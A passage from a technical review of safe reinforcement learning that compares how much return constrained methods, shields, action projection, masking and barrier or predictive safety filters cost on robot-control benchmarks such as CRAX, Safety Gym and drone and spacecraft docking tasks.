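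CRAX has eight tasks at three levels. Goal, Push and Circle are harder versions of older tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores. Velocity is closer to the original, and PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of about 3,000 on it in both suites with the ant and closely matched settings. In Height a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, in Pathway a two-legged walker must avoid stepping in certain places, and in Lift a six-legged robot must walk with some of its feet off the ground. Reach uses a two-jointed arm. Some hazards are now solid, and in others the cost grows as the robot moves further in.

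The table compares the best of seven constrained methods with unconstrained PPO. Each cell lists the highest reward a constrained method achieved at an average cost below 25, the name of that method, and PPO's reward.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 34.3 (PPO-Lagrangian) / 36.6 | 73.3 (FOCOPS) / 30.0 | 56.0 (P3O) / 25.7 |
| Point Push | 64.3 (FOCOPS) / 64.5 | 40.5 (FOCOPS) / 54.6 | 40.8 (FOCOPS) / 49.5 |
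| Point Circle | 114.5 (CRPO) / 127.0 | 88.4 (CRPO) / 127.2 | 57.7 (FOCOPS) / 127.5 |
| Reacher Reach | 176.6 (PPOSauté) / 205.9 | 186.9 (CRPO) / 203.6 | 125.4 (FOCOPS) / 206.2 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,443 (PPO-Lagrangian) / 5,376 | 1,786 (P3O) / 5,966 | 903 (PPOPID) / 2,583 |
| Humanoid Height | 4,848 (PPOSauté) / 5,230 | 2,311 (P3O) / 3,532 | 2,753 (P3O) / 3,868 |
| Walker Pathway | 9,137 (P3O) / 8,262 | 7,461 (P3O) / 10,434 | 4,303 (PPOCost) / 11,025 |
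| Spider Lift | 16.6 (P3O) / 16.8 | 13.6 (P3O) / 17.0 | 0.1 (P3O) / 15.6 |

At level 1, the best constrained agent earned at least 86 percent of PPO's reward on seven of the eight tasks. At level 3, it earned less than half of PPO's reward on four of them. These figures overstate what any single method achieved, because they take the best of seven methods on each task and no method was best throughout. PPO-Lagrangian was the only one to stay within the budget on every task at levels 2 and 3, but it did so partly by earning little reward. At level 3 it earned 5.8 on Point Push, where FOCOPS earned 40.8, and 0.0 on Spider Lift.

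On levels 2 and 3 of Point Goal, the best constrained agents earned more than twice as much reward as PPO. Solid hazards might explain part of this gap, since a robot that bumps into things also reaches fewer goals. They can't explain all of it, because at level 2 PPOSauté earned twice as much reward as PPO while being less safe (reward 61.3, cost 126.9). PPO was therefore still far below J_free after 500 million training steps.

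On two tasks the budget hardly matters. PPO ignored the cost, but its cost still finished below the budget of 25 on level 1 of Humanoid Height and on levels 1 and 2 of Walker Pathway. Any reward that a constrained method loses to PPO on those levels is a learning loss, because PPO's policy was already within the budget. On level 1 of Walker Pathway, FOCOPS earned a reward of 877 and PPO earned 8,262, and none of that 89 percent loss was necessary to stay within the budget. Tomilin and colleagues also found, in a sweep of training settings, that reward depends much more on ordinary learning parameters than on the ones that control safety.

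Some of the results in the table depend on the cut-off at 25. Constrained methods tend to use up the whole budget, so their costs cluster around 25. On level 1 of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned 37.2, more than PPO, but doesn't count as safe because its cost was 25.1.

CRAX has no results for a cost budget of zero, the case that matters for a certified layer. The nearest evidence is a test of PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. If that pattern continued down to zero, removing the last few units of cost would reduce reward the most. The ant and humanoid results from OmniSafe suggest this doesn't happen on every task.

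CRAX also has a better measure of safety during training. Write C(t) for the average cost per episode after t training steps, and T for the total number of steps. The cumulative violation is then the average excess over the budget, as a fraction of the budget:

cumulative violation = (1 / dT) ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

Cumulative violation separates the two agents with the same cost rate. The agent with a steady cost of 20 has a cumulative violation of 0. The agent that alternates between 0 and 40 exceeds the budget of 25 by 15 half the time, so its average excess is 7.5, or 0.3 of the budget. The metric also includes violations during training, which a table of final results leaves out. On Humanoid Velocity, P3O finished training with a cost of 19.3, within the budget, but its average excess during training was larger than the budget itself.

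### Why certified layers fit these tasks badly

A filter has to predict what an action will do, but Safety Gym doesn't give the agent equations that relate its motors to its movement. After each step, the agent receives an observation, a reward and the cost. GUARD includes only algorithms that don't need a model, and none of CRAX's published baselines uses one.

Safety Gym's observations are also a difficulty, because its robots detect their surroundings with a simulated lidar, which reports how close objects are in each direction. A verifier that needs exact positions has to get them from the simulator, which gives the filter information that the agent and the unfiltered baselines lack.

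A robot can drive through most of the hazards. Suppose crossing one takes 10 steps and saves a long detour. Under a budget of 25 hazard steps per episode, an agent can take the short cut twice in every episode and still count as safe. A certified layer keeps the robot out of the hazard entirely, so it has to take the detour every time. The difference between the two returns therefore shows what the short cuts are worth, but it is weak evidence of how good the layer is.

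Random layouts can also start the robot outside the safe set, where a layer's guarantee doesn't apply. In Safety-Gymnasium's Run task, the robot starts at a fixed speed in a random direction. If a forbidden area lies ahead within the stopping distance, a violation is certain whatever the filter does. This uses only a few units of an agent's cost budget, but it means a certified layer has no action it can certify on the first step.

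Moving objects create a similar problem. A filter often relies on a fallback such as stopping, which is safe near a pillar but not in the path of a moving gremlin. GUARD's ghosts follow the robot, so the filter can't rely on stopping at all. The verifier would need limits on how fast these objects move and how sharply they turn, and would have to assume the most dangerous motion within those limits.

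Safety Gym scales every motor command to the range from −1 to 1, and Ray and colleagues warn that this scaling can affect methods that project actions. The nearest safe action in scaled units may not be the nearest in force or energy.

### How researchers adapt the tasks

Researchers who test filters have dealt with this in two ways. Some change the benchmark. Oh and colleagues, for example, fixed the layouts in Safety Gymnasium and used the simulator to predict what the robot would do. Predicting with the simulator removes the need for equations, but any guarantee then applies only to that simulator. Tomilin and colleagues note that even two versions of MuJoCo, the physics engine behind all four of the larger suites, handle contacts between objects differently.

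Other researchers avoid these suites and use systems whose equations they can write down. Krasowski and colleagues use a pendulum and a quadrotor, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use drones.

Of the suites described here, only safe-control-gym supplies a model. It gives the controller symbolic equations of motion for the cart and the quadrotor, which an engineer can use to build a barrier function or a predictive filter. But these systems are much simpler than the robots in the other suites. A certified filter for Doggo would need a model of four legs striking the ground, with a limit on the model's error, and none of the suites supplies such a model.

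## How much return do shields and action replacement, projection or masking cost?

The most controlled measurements of these layers come from small systems with known equations. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on reinforcement learning with hard guarantees, but no comprehensive comparison of the methods. They therefore tested replacement, projection and masking on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, each of which has to reach a target and stay there.

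### One certified set for every layer

For each task, they computed a set of states in which some action always keeps the system inside, whatever disturbance occurs within fixed bounds. The set has flat faces and can be written as Cs ≤ q, with one row of C and q for each face. The region that encloses every possible next state has a centre c, and a matrix G describes its extent. The action passes if:

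Cc + |CG|·1 ≤ q

Here **1** is a column of ones. The first term gives the centre's position relative to each face, and the second gives the furthest the region can extend towards that face.

All the layers used the same set and the same test, so this experiment nearly isolates the learning loss. For a given set of actions, replacement and projection have the same J_cert. Masking may have a lower J_cert because its rescaling discards some certified actions. As in the balancing tasks of Markgraf and colleagues, the constraint itself should barely reduce return.

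Krasowski and colleagues trained five algorithms: TD3, SAC, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). They used ten seeds for each configuration and trained for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor, then ran 30 test episodes.

On the pendulum, the layer hardly mattered. Nearly all the agents scored between −0.06 and −0.15, with or without one. The quadrotor results varied much more:

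| | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without a layer | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Violation rate without a layer | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Reward with random replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Reward with failsafe replacement | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Reward with projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

Masked agents scored −0.43 with continuous PPO, −0.25 with discrete PPO and −0.16 with TD3. With DQN, they scored −0.15, while all other agents, including those without a safety layer, scored between −0.05 and −0.09.

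The quadrotor's reward formula gives values between 0 and 1, but the published results are negative. They would fit the formula if 1 had been subtracted, which would make 0 roughly a perfect score. Differences between these rewards are meaningful, but percentage losses are not, because they depend on which score is set to zero.

### The average baseline describes no agent

Replacement and projection with a penalty for triggering the safety layer both ended training above the average of the five unfiltered baselines. In the test episodes, the baselines averaged about −0.56, but none scored close to that. Three failed almost completely, and the other two scored −0.11 or better.

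A layer's measured effect on reward therefore depends on the baseline. Random replacement raises the reward by 0.71 compared with unfiltered TD3 but lowers it by 0.02 compared with unfiltered discrete PPO. Compared with the same PPO baseline, masking lowers the reward by 0.14 and projection by 0.23. An engineer would not choose an algorithm that fails at this task without a layer, so the comparison with discrete PPO or DQN is more informative. Averages that include the failed baselines make the layers look better than they are.

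The baselines' failures are also a little puzzling. Krasowski and colleagues report that TD3 converged significantly faster than the other baselines in training but had the lowest test score. Slow learning is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, and I would not treat the gain of 0.71 as typical.

The finding that replacement performs best on average depends heavily on discrete PPO. Across the four algorithms in the table, random replacement averages −0.215 and projection −0.275. Without discrete PPO, the averages are −0.24 and −0.25. Masking did best of the three methods with TD3 and worst with continuous PPO, so the ranking depends on the learning algorithm.

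Return also depends on the choice of replacement action. With discrete PPO, TD3 and SAC, random certified actions gave higher returns than the failsafe controller, but with continuous PPO they gave lower returns. Random actions may help because they give the agent more varied experience than a failsafe, which responds the same way each time.

### Which action and reward does the agent store?

When a layer changes an action, the learning algorithm can record what happened in several ways. Suppose the car's agent proposes an acceleration of 0, the layer executes −4, and the environment returns a reward of 3. With a penalty of 1 for triggering the layer, the four options that Krasowski and colleagues compare are:

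| Learning tuple | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 3 |
| Adaption penalty | 0 | 2 |
| Safe action | −4 | 3 |
| Both | 0, and separately −4 | 2, and separately 3 |

All four also store the state before the action and the state that actually followed. The results in the previous table use the naive tuple, with the layer counted as part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem.

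The safe-action tuple correctly records the executed action, but it can distort PPO's updates. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it estimates how to improve the current policy from actions that policy chose. If the safety layer chose most of the stored actions, the estimate no longer describes the policy. With discrete PPO and random replacement, switching from the naive tuple to the safe-action tuple lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised the intervention rate from 2 to 82 percent. TD3 and SAC are off-policy, so they can learn from actions that another controller chose. With random replacement, the same switch changed their rewards by at most 0.01.

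Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the training curves that storing the safe action helps projection and harms replacement. They suggest that projection changes actions less, so the executed action is more likely to be one the policy could have chosen. The quadrotor test results only partly support their conclusion. With projection, storing the safe action raised TD3's reward from −0.25 to −0.21 and SAC's by 0.01, but PPO's reward fell to −0.44 in both versions.

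With the safe-action tuple, the layer changed between 68 and 86 percent of those PPO agents' actions, so it was evidently controlling most of the flight. The agents still scored between −0.42 and −0.44, which may be roughly what the layer can achieve with an agent that has learned very little. That is far better than the score of an unfiltered agent that has lost control.

The adaption penalty was the best option overall in training. In the test episodes, its average benefit across the same four algorithms was about 0.03 for both random replacement and projection. With discrete PPO and projection, the penalty raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24 and reduced interventions from 46 to 2 percent of steps, but with TD3 and random replacement, it lowered the reward from −0.19 to −0.21.

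In principle, this penalty does not reduce the best return available behind the layer, because the best certified policy can propose each of its actions directly and so never incurs the penalty. During learning, however, an agent that explores by adding noise to its actions will sometimes overshoot the edge of the certified set, and a large penalty can teach it to stay too far from that edge. Krasowski and colleagues used a simple constant penalty and warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning.

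### Shields for finite models

With the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent can instead rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. This can preserve more return than projection. In the earlier example of a robot heading for a pillar, such a shield would have steered right for a return of 8 instead of left for a return of 5.

According to Krasowski and colleagues, the work of building such a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, so the method suits only small problems. The shielding papers in their survey therefore use grid worlds and simplified driving tasks. Return measured in a grid world is weak evidence of how much return a robot with continuous motion would lose by using a shield.

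When the environment is random, a shield may be unable to rule out failure. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, points out that probabilistic shields can then only limit the chance of a violation. The loss of return depends on that limit and can change abruptly as the limit changes. Suppose three actions have failure risks of 1, 2 and 10 percent and bring returns of 4, 6 and 9. If a shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, the best available return is 6. Allowing five times the lowest risk changes nothing, but allowing ten times raises the best return to 9. The loss measured at one limit is therefore a poor guide to the loss at others. The drone tests described earlier varied the limit but measured the share of actions allowed, not the return.

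Formal verification can also produce a shield for continuous systems, as in Anderson and colleagues' Revel method. But they compared Revel with DDPG, a different learning method, rather than comparing the same agent with and without its shield.

### Changing the backup instead of the test

Model predictive shielding allows an action only if a backup policy could still recover after it. This check determines how often the layer intervenes, and the backup policy determines how much return is lost each time. A backup that always brakes the car at −8 is safe, but it loses return unnecessarily when −4 would be enough.

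Dynamic model predictive shielding improves the second part by adding a planner to the backup policy, according to Sauer. The planner searches for actions that are both safe and likely to earn a high return, so it could find the gentler braking, or steer around the obstacle and keep going. Both versions need accurate knowledge of the environment.

The original method was tested on a bicycle model and a pole balanced on a cart, and Krasowski and colleagues classify it as deployment-only. An agent trained without the shield could not adapt to it, so any measured loss includes the effect of adding the shield after training.

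### Shields that learn what is safe

Sauer also tested shields that need no model in advance. These shields are not certified, but researchers can use them when no verifier is available. SEditor trains two policies together, one that proposes actions to earn reward and one that edits those actions for safety. SPICE learns a model of the environment and uses it to replace actions that it predicts will be unsafe. Sauer compared these shields with CPO, PPO and PPO-Lagrangian, using five seeds per method.

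On four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, SEditor often finished with a return 20 to 30 percent higher than the other methods. On level 2 of Point Goal, its return was almost three times as high. But SEditor also had larger neural networks, which may explain part of the difference. The cost limit was also lenient. Sauer ended each episode at its first violation, and the limit allowed a violation in 39.4 percent of episodes. When he tightened the limit to 10 percent on level 1 of Point Goal, SEditor kept its return but exceeded the limit, while CPO met the limit but lost return.

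SPICE could not run on these tasks because its model-learning software could not cope with the lidar readings. On a simpler task called MidObstacle, where a vehicle must drive around an obstacle to a goal, it had by far the fewest crashes in training:

| Method | Average crashes during training |
|---|---|
| PPO | 61,421 |
| SEditor | 2,056 |
| CPO | 1,140 |
| SPICE | 29 |

SPICE earned a lower return than CPO and SEditor on this task, but it was at a disadvantage because Sauer tuned the other three methods in the table separately for each task and left SPICE untuned, since it trains too slowly. The crash counts, however, favour SPICE because it gathers some of its experience inside its learned model, so it takes fewer steps in the real environment and has fewer chances to crash there.

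PPO earned a high return on MidObstacle even though it learned to drive straight into the obstacle. The reward at each step is negative and depends on the distance to the goal. A crash ends the episode and prevents further penalties, so crashing early can score better than a long, safe trip. A shield that prevents the crash will therefore appear to reduce return, but most of that reduction comes from the way the designer wrote the reward.

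In another task, CarRacing, the vehicle has to drive to a goal and back. SPICE learned to avoid the obstacle but never completed the task, and neither did any of the other methods. SPICE's low return there is therefore weak evidence of how much safety reduces return.

### MASE keeps to a budget in every episode

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called MASE, which resembles a mask but learns the cost of actions from experience. For each state and action, it keeps an estimate μ of the cost and an error bound Γ. The agent may take only actions that satisfy:

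min(1, μ(s, a) + Γ(s, a)) ≤ b

Here b is the budget left in the episode. After a step with cost g, it becomes (b − g)/γ, where γ is the discount factor for costs. If no action in the next state passes the test, the agent makes an emergency stop. The episode ends, the robot returns to its starting state, and the agent receives a penalty for the action that led to the stop.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

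- The error bound must hold for every state and action with probability at least 1 − δ.
- An emergency stop must be available in every state and must always return the system safely to its start.
- The best safe policy must always stay below the cost threshold by some margin ζ, which ensures that an acceptable policy exists.

Only the first two are needed for safety, while the margin affects the return. Wachi and colleagues prove that the emergency-stop penalty leaves the best safe policy unchanged if every error bound is at most ζ/2 and the penalty is large enough. The error bound then fits within the safety margin, so every action the best policy needs passes the test, and the penalty outweighs any reward the agent could gain from a route that ends in a stop.

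The MASE experiments used level 1 of Point Goal and Car Goal in Safety Gym, with five seeds and a budget of 20. The obstacles were placed in fixed positions so that a solution existed. MASE stayed within the budget in every episode, including during training. TRPO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it both during training and after convergence. Sauté RL, which lets the agent observe its remaining budget, exceeded it in some episodes.

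Staying within a budget of 20 is a much weaker requirement than never entering a hazard. Each step costs at most 1, so the mask can block actions only when less than one unit of budget remains. Costs are also discounted by 1 percent per step, so a hazard entered late in the episode uses less of the budget.

After convergence on Car Goal, MASE earned less reward than the baselines, although Wachi and colleagues describe its policy as near-optimal. They suggest that conservative error bounds triggered unnecessary stops and prevented the agent from exploring. Some of the difference must also come from the constraint, because the baselines exceeded the budget.

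The theory only partly covers this experiment. The safety theorem for the practical version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty. The experiment used a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several such models, and the theorem's bound does not automatically apply to it. The optimality proof also requires a penalty above about 2.3 million for a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000-step episodes, but the experiment's settings list a penalty of −1.

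The emergency stop is the hardest assumption to meet outside a simulator. Wachi and colleagues use planetary rovers to motivate safe exploration, but nobody can carry a rover on Mars back to its starting point. They acknowledge that human intervention can be expensive in remote or dangerous places, and suggest that future agents could learn to return to the start by themselves.

### The measured differences

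In the table below, a positive change means the agent with the layer earned a higher return than the baseline. The quadrotor rows use the naive tuple and random replacement.

| Study and task | Layer | Baseline | Seeds | Guarantee | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues, pendulum | Replacement, projection or masking | Same algorithm without a layer | 10 | Hard, if the model holds | Less than 0.1 either way |
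| Krasowski and colleagues, quadrotor | Replacement | Discrete PPO | 10 | Hard, if the model holds | −0.02 |
| Krasowski and colleagues, quadrotor | Masking | Discrete PPO | 10 | Hard, if the model holds | −0.14 |
| Krasowski and colleagues, quadrotor | Projection | Discrete PPO | 10 | Hard, if the model holds | −0.23 |
| Krasowski and colleagues, quadrotor | Replacement | TD3 | 10 | Hard, if the model holds | +0.71 |
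| Sauer, navigation tasks | SEditor | CPO, PPO and PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | None | Often +20 to 30% |
| Sauer, MidObstacle | SPICE | CPO | 5 | None | Negative |
| Wachi and colleagues, Car Goal | MASE | TRPO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | Budget met with high probability, if the assumptions hold | Negative |

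## How much do barrier and predictive filters cost, and does training with the filter help?

An engineer can train an agent with a safety filter or add the filter after training. To compare the two, researchers train one agent with the filter and one without, then test each agent with and without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this with their predictive filter in the simulated figure-of-eight flights, where the maximum return is 250.

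| | Tested without the filter | Tested with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the filter | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| Trained with the filter | 31.2 | 214.1 |

The 222.1 belongs to an ordinary agent that is free to violate its constraints. Its return drops to 200.2 behind a filter it has never met. The agent that trained with the filter earns 214.1 with it and almost nothing alone. Three differences summarise the table:

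cost of adding the filter afterwards = 222.1 − 200.2 = 21.9

gain from training with the filter = 214.1 − 200.2 = 13.9

dependence on the filter = 214.1 − 31.2 = 182.9

The loss usually reported compares an unfiltered agent with one that trained and flew with the filter. It therefore equals the loss from adding the filter after training minus the gain from training with it. Here the reported loss is 8.0, or 3.6 percent, while adding the filter only after training loses 9.9 percent. The optimality theorem doesn't apply to the 200.2 scored in that second case, because the agent trained without the filter.

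If the filter always stays on, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume, the policy's dependence on it does no harm. The dependence matters if the filter is used only during training or might fail in flight.

### Three changes to training

The agent in the bottom row trained with three changes at once:

- **Filtering actions.** The filter corrects the agent's actions during training, while PPO stores the action that the agent proposed.
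- **Penalising corrections.** The agent learns from the reward minus α‖a − e‖², where a is the proposed action, e is the executed one and α is a weight.
- **Safe resets.** The simulator draws a random starting state and asks the filter for a safe plan. If there is none, it draws again, so every episode starts inside the safe set.

The researchers trained agents with all eight combinations of these changes, using five seeds each, and tested them with the filter on. Filtering actions reduced violations during training to nearly zero, especially when combined with safe resets. Penalising corrections reduced violations and chattering and raised the return. Safe resets sped up learning and raised the return. Using all three changes gave the highest return, the fewest violations and the third-lowest input-change norm. Safe resets help by themselves, so the gain of 13.9 is not all due to the filter's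 corrections.

A penalty can also help an agent that trains without a filter. In these results, the violation penalty is a fixed amount subtracted for each step outside the limits:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input-change norm with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
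| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

The violation penalty alone, with no filter in training, recovered 10.1 of the 13.9 points. That leaves an advantage of 3.8 points for the three changes, which is small compared with standard deviations of about 14. Safety is the stronger reason to filter during training, because even the agents with this penalty violated a constraint on 67 percent of training steps, compared with about 0.2 percent for the filtered agents.

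An agent's dependence on the filter can be adjusted. Raising α from 1 to 10 reduced the return with the filter by 1.6 percent and raised the return without it from 31.2 to 210.7. The unfiltered returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50, and these agents were still not safe without the filter.

The position constraint explains little of the shortfall from the maximum of 250. The drone had to stay within an area 5 percent smaller than the figure of eight, but the reward per step is exp(−2 × squared distance from the reference), so stopping 10 centimetres short at the tip of a loop would reduce the reward at that moment by only 2 percent. Most of the shortfall probably comes from imperfect learning and the filter's conservatism, although the limits on speed and tilt may also contribute.

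Agents trained with the filter passed a return of 200 in 40 percent as many steps as agents with standard training, but each step took five times as long, so they needed about twice the computing time. With the slower simulator used to prepare for real flights, the filter added only about 14 percent to the time per step.

On the real Crazyflie, each method flew five times with the filter on, and the maximum return was 375. The agent with all three changes and α = 1 achieved 316.1, which was 20 percent more than the 263.5 from standard training without a penalty. Adding a violation penalty of 1 raised the standard return to 311.7 and reduced the advantage to 1.4 percent. The penalised standard agent also flew more smoothly, with an input-change norm of 143.8 against 199.9. The researchers report no returns for real flights without the filter, so these results compare training methods and do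 not measure how much the filter reduces the return.

### 880 agents and four kinds of filter

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) applied the same design to 880 agents, after finding that many published comparisons favoured the safe method. They trained PPO and SAC agents to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. They used ten seeds for each combination of settings and tested each trained agent for 100 episodes with its filter and 100 without.

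The study compared two ways of intervening. A switching filter, called simplex in the study, hands control to a backup controller, while a barrier filter corrects the action as little as possible. Each has an explicit version, which uses a formula for the safe set worked out in advance, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller to check that it could keep the system safe.

There were also five training configurations:

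- no filter
- no filter, with a penalty for violations
- a filter
- a filter, with a penalty for interventions
- a filter, with the executed action stored in place of the proposed one

In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit along the way rises with distance from the target and is about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres. A good flight has a return of about 2, but every step over the limit reduces the return by at least 0.1. The returns therefore mix task performance with safety, so the success rate is a better measure of whether the agent can dock.

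The table shows PPO's percentage success rates in two-dimensional docking, first with the filter on and then, after the slash, with it off.

| Filter | Trained without filter or penalty | Trained without filter, with violation penalty | Trained with filter, no penalty | Trained with filter and intervention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 60 / 47 | 67 / 68 | 85 / 83 | 88 / 89 |
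| Implicit switching | 73 / 27 | 91 / 93 | 92 / 34 | 73 / 46 |
| Explicit barrier | 61 / 37 | 68 / 69 | 96 / 23 | 93 / 80 |
| Implicit barrier | 49 / 20 | 78 / 76 | 96 / 19 | 95 / 77 |

Agents trained with a barrier filter and no penalty for its interventions docked in 96 percent of tests with the filter and about 20 percent without it. Adding the penalty raised the success rate without the filter to nearly 80 percent. But without the filter, those agents still broke the speed limit on more than 150 steps per episode, and the average return of those trained with the explicit barrier fell from 1.8 to −15.3.

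Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. Agents with identical settings differed in this from seed to seed, and dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC.

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit switching filter for training. PPO agents trained with this filter and an intervention penalty earned nearly the same return when tested with the filter (2.08) as without it (2.06). They triggered the filter on about one step per episode in two dimensions and never in three, where they docked in 93 percent of unfiltered tests. Agents trained with the explicit barrier filter and the same penalty triggered it on 199 steps per episode in two dimensions and 65 in three. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that agents gather more varied experience with a switching filter because it intervenes only at the last moment, while a barrier filter repeatedly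 pushes them away from the boundary.

Chance may explain part of this ranking. As described, the four groups of PPO agents that trained without a filter or penalty had the same training and the same unfiltered test, and differed only in which filter the researchers later switched on. Yet their unfiltered success rates in two dimensions ranged from 20 to 47 percent. The groups that trained with a violation penalty and no filter ranged from 68 to 93 percent. The 89 percent for the explicit switching filter lies inside that range, so it is weak evidence that training with the filter beats a simple penalty. Hamilton and colleagues rank the violation penalty without a filter as the most effective configuration, and the filter with an intervention penalty as the best choice when training itself has to be safe.

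### When adding a filter afterwards is free

The agents that trained with a violation penalty and no filter had mostly learned to obey the speed limit, and adding a filter after training barely changed their performance. In seven of the eight combinations of filter and docking task, PPO's average return changed by less than 0.1 and its success rate by less than 3 percentage points. In the two-dimensional task, the explicit barrier filter altered 17 percent of these agents' actions, although without it they broke the limit on only about one step per episode. The filter was clearly cautious, but its many small corrections did not stop the agents from docking.

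The exception was the implicit barrier filter in three dimensions, which intervened on every step and reduced the success rate from 80 to 3 percent. The three groups of agents that trained with it had the same average return to four decimal places, −10.4772, so the agents evidently had no influence on the flight. Either this filter had a fault or its safe set was far too small for the task.

The explicit switching filter seems to have had the opposite problem with reckless agents, failing to always enforce the speed limit. With the filter on, PPO agents trained without a filter or penalty averaged a return of −25.5. Interventions, a crash and movement away from the target can account for less than 3 points of that, so most of it must come from speeding. The returns measured with this filter therefore do not purely reflect the performance of safe agents.

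The evidence that on-policy algorithms benefit more from filters is also limited. SAC hardly learned to dock. Its highest success rate in two dimensions was 6 percent, and Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that the reward was designed with PPO in mind. On the pendulum, PPO and SAC did well with or without a filter in training, except when PPO stored executed actions. Those PPO agents earned 851 out of 1,000 with the filter and 307 without it, while SAC earned about 985 either way. Krasowski and colleagues found the same weakness in PPO on their quadrotor.

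### Barrier filters from 2019 to 2026

The pendulum task comes from Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), who combined a barrier filter with reinforcement learning in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*. According to Hamilton and colleagues, they used the task to show the advantages of safe learning over standard methods. Hamilton and colleagues kept the starting conditions and the constraint. Their standard PPO and SAC agents scored 987 and 983 out of 1,000 without a filter, and adding a switching filter after training changed each score by at most one point. A filter therefore makes almost no difference to a trained agent's reward on this task. The result does not test Cheng and colleagues' barrier filter or show how much a filter helps during training, when an inexperienced agent would often drop the pendulum.

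A barrier filter can reduce performance more when the agent has to get past an obstacle. If a robot drives straight towards a goal behind a pillar, the filter removes the part of its velocity that points into the pillar. When the robot is heading for the pillar's centre, this removes all of its velocity, so it stops permanently without colliding. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes how adding a filter to a stable controller can create such unwanted resting points, as well as endless loops and trajectories that grow without limit. The paper proposes optimising the controller and filter together, using simulated runs of the combined system. For linear systems with obstacles, this removed resting points that had attracted nearby trajectories, and the system still never left the safe set.

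Training with the filter lets an agent learn its own way around the pillar, but it can also create the dependence on the filter that Hamilton and colleagues measured. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained one agent with a barrier filter, one with a reward based on the barrier, one with both and one with neither, then tested them in 1,000 random environments. The filter-only agent did well with the filter on but markedly worse once it was removed. The agent trained with both held up best when the dynamics differed from those in training. In the example they show, it also reached the goal without the filter while the others failed, although no agent has a certificate when it runs without its filter.

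A filter can also appear not to reduce returns because it rarely changes the agent's actions. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests barrier filters built on Koopman models, which approximate a system's motion with linear equations in a larger set of variables. The barrier value is negative when a safety limit is violated. On a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor, it stayed above zero for nearly all of training. On two simulated running robots with a speed limit, its lowest value per episode stayed around −7.8 and −18.8, because the filter's conditions were so loose that almost any action met them. Comparing returns with and without such a filter would show no loss, but the robots would break the speed limit in both cases.

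### Learned filters without a certificate

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the barrier formula with neural networks. One network estimates the worst harm that will follow from an action, and another learns to make small corrections that keep this estimate below a threshold. The task agent then trains using PPO with the filter active. *FAITH* states that the filter has no formal guarantee because the estimate can be wrong.

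One of their tasks is simple enough to solve exactly, so it comes close to measuring the gaps between J_free, J_safe and the trained agent's return. An object moves along a line with limited acceleration. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away.

| Method | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained through an exact barrier | −219.40 | 100% |
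| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH, agent not trained through the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| PPO trained through a simplified barrier, gain 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained through a simplified barrier, gain 3 | −187.46 | 0% |

The unsafe agent in the last row shows that J_free is at least −187.46, so the constraint alone causes a loss of at least 31.9. The exact barrier adds 0.03 to that loss. The simplified barrier ignores the limit on acceleration, so it has no valid certificate. At a gain of 0.5, it adds 22.0 to the constraint's loss, an increase of about two thirds, and a few episodes still fail.

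Training through the filter mattered more on a version of the Car Circle task from Safety-Gymnasium. Without it, the return fell 53 percent, from 19.20 to 8.96, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100 to 98.4 percent. The comparison covers three seeds, and the filter also differed between the two conditions because it learned from different actions. But a new PPO agent that trained through a finished, fixed filter earned a return of 18.46, which supports the explanation that agents need to adapt to the filter.

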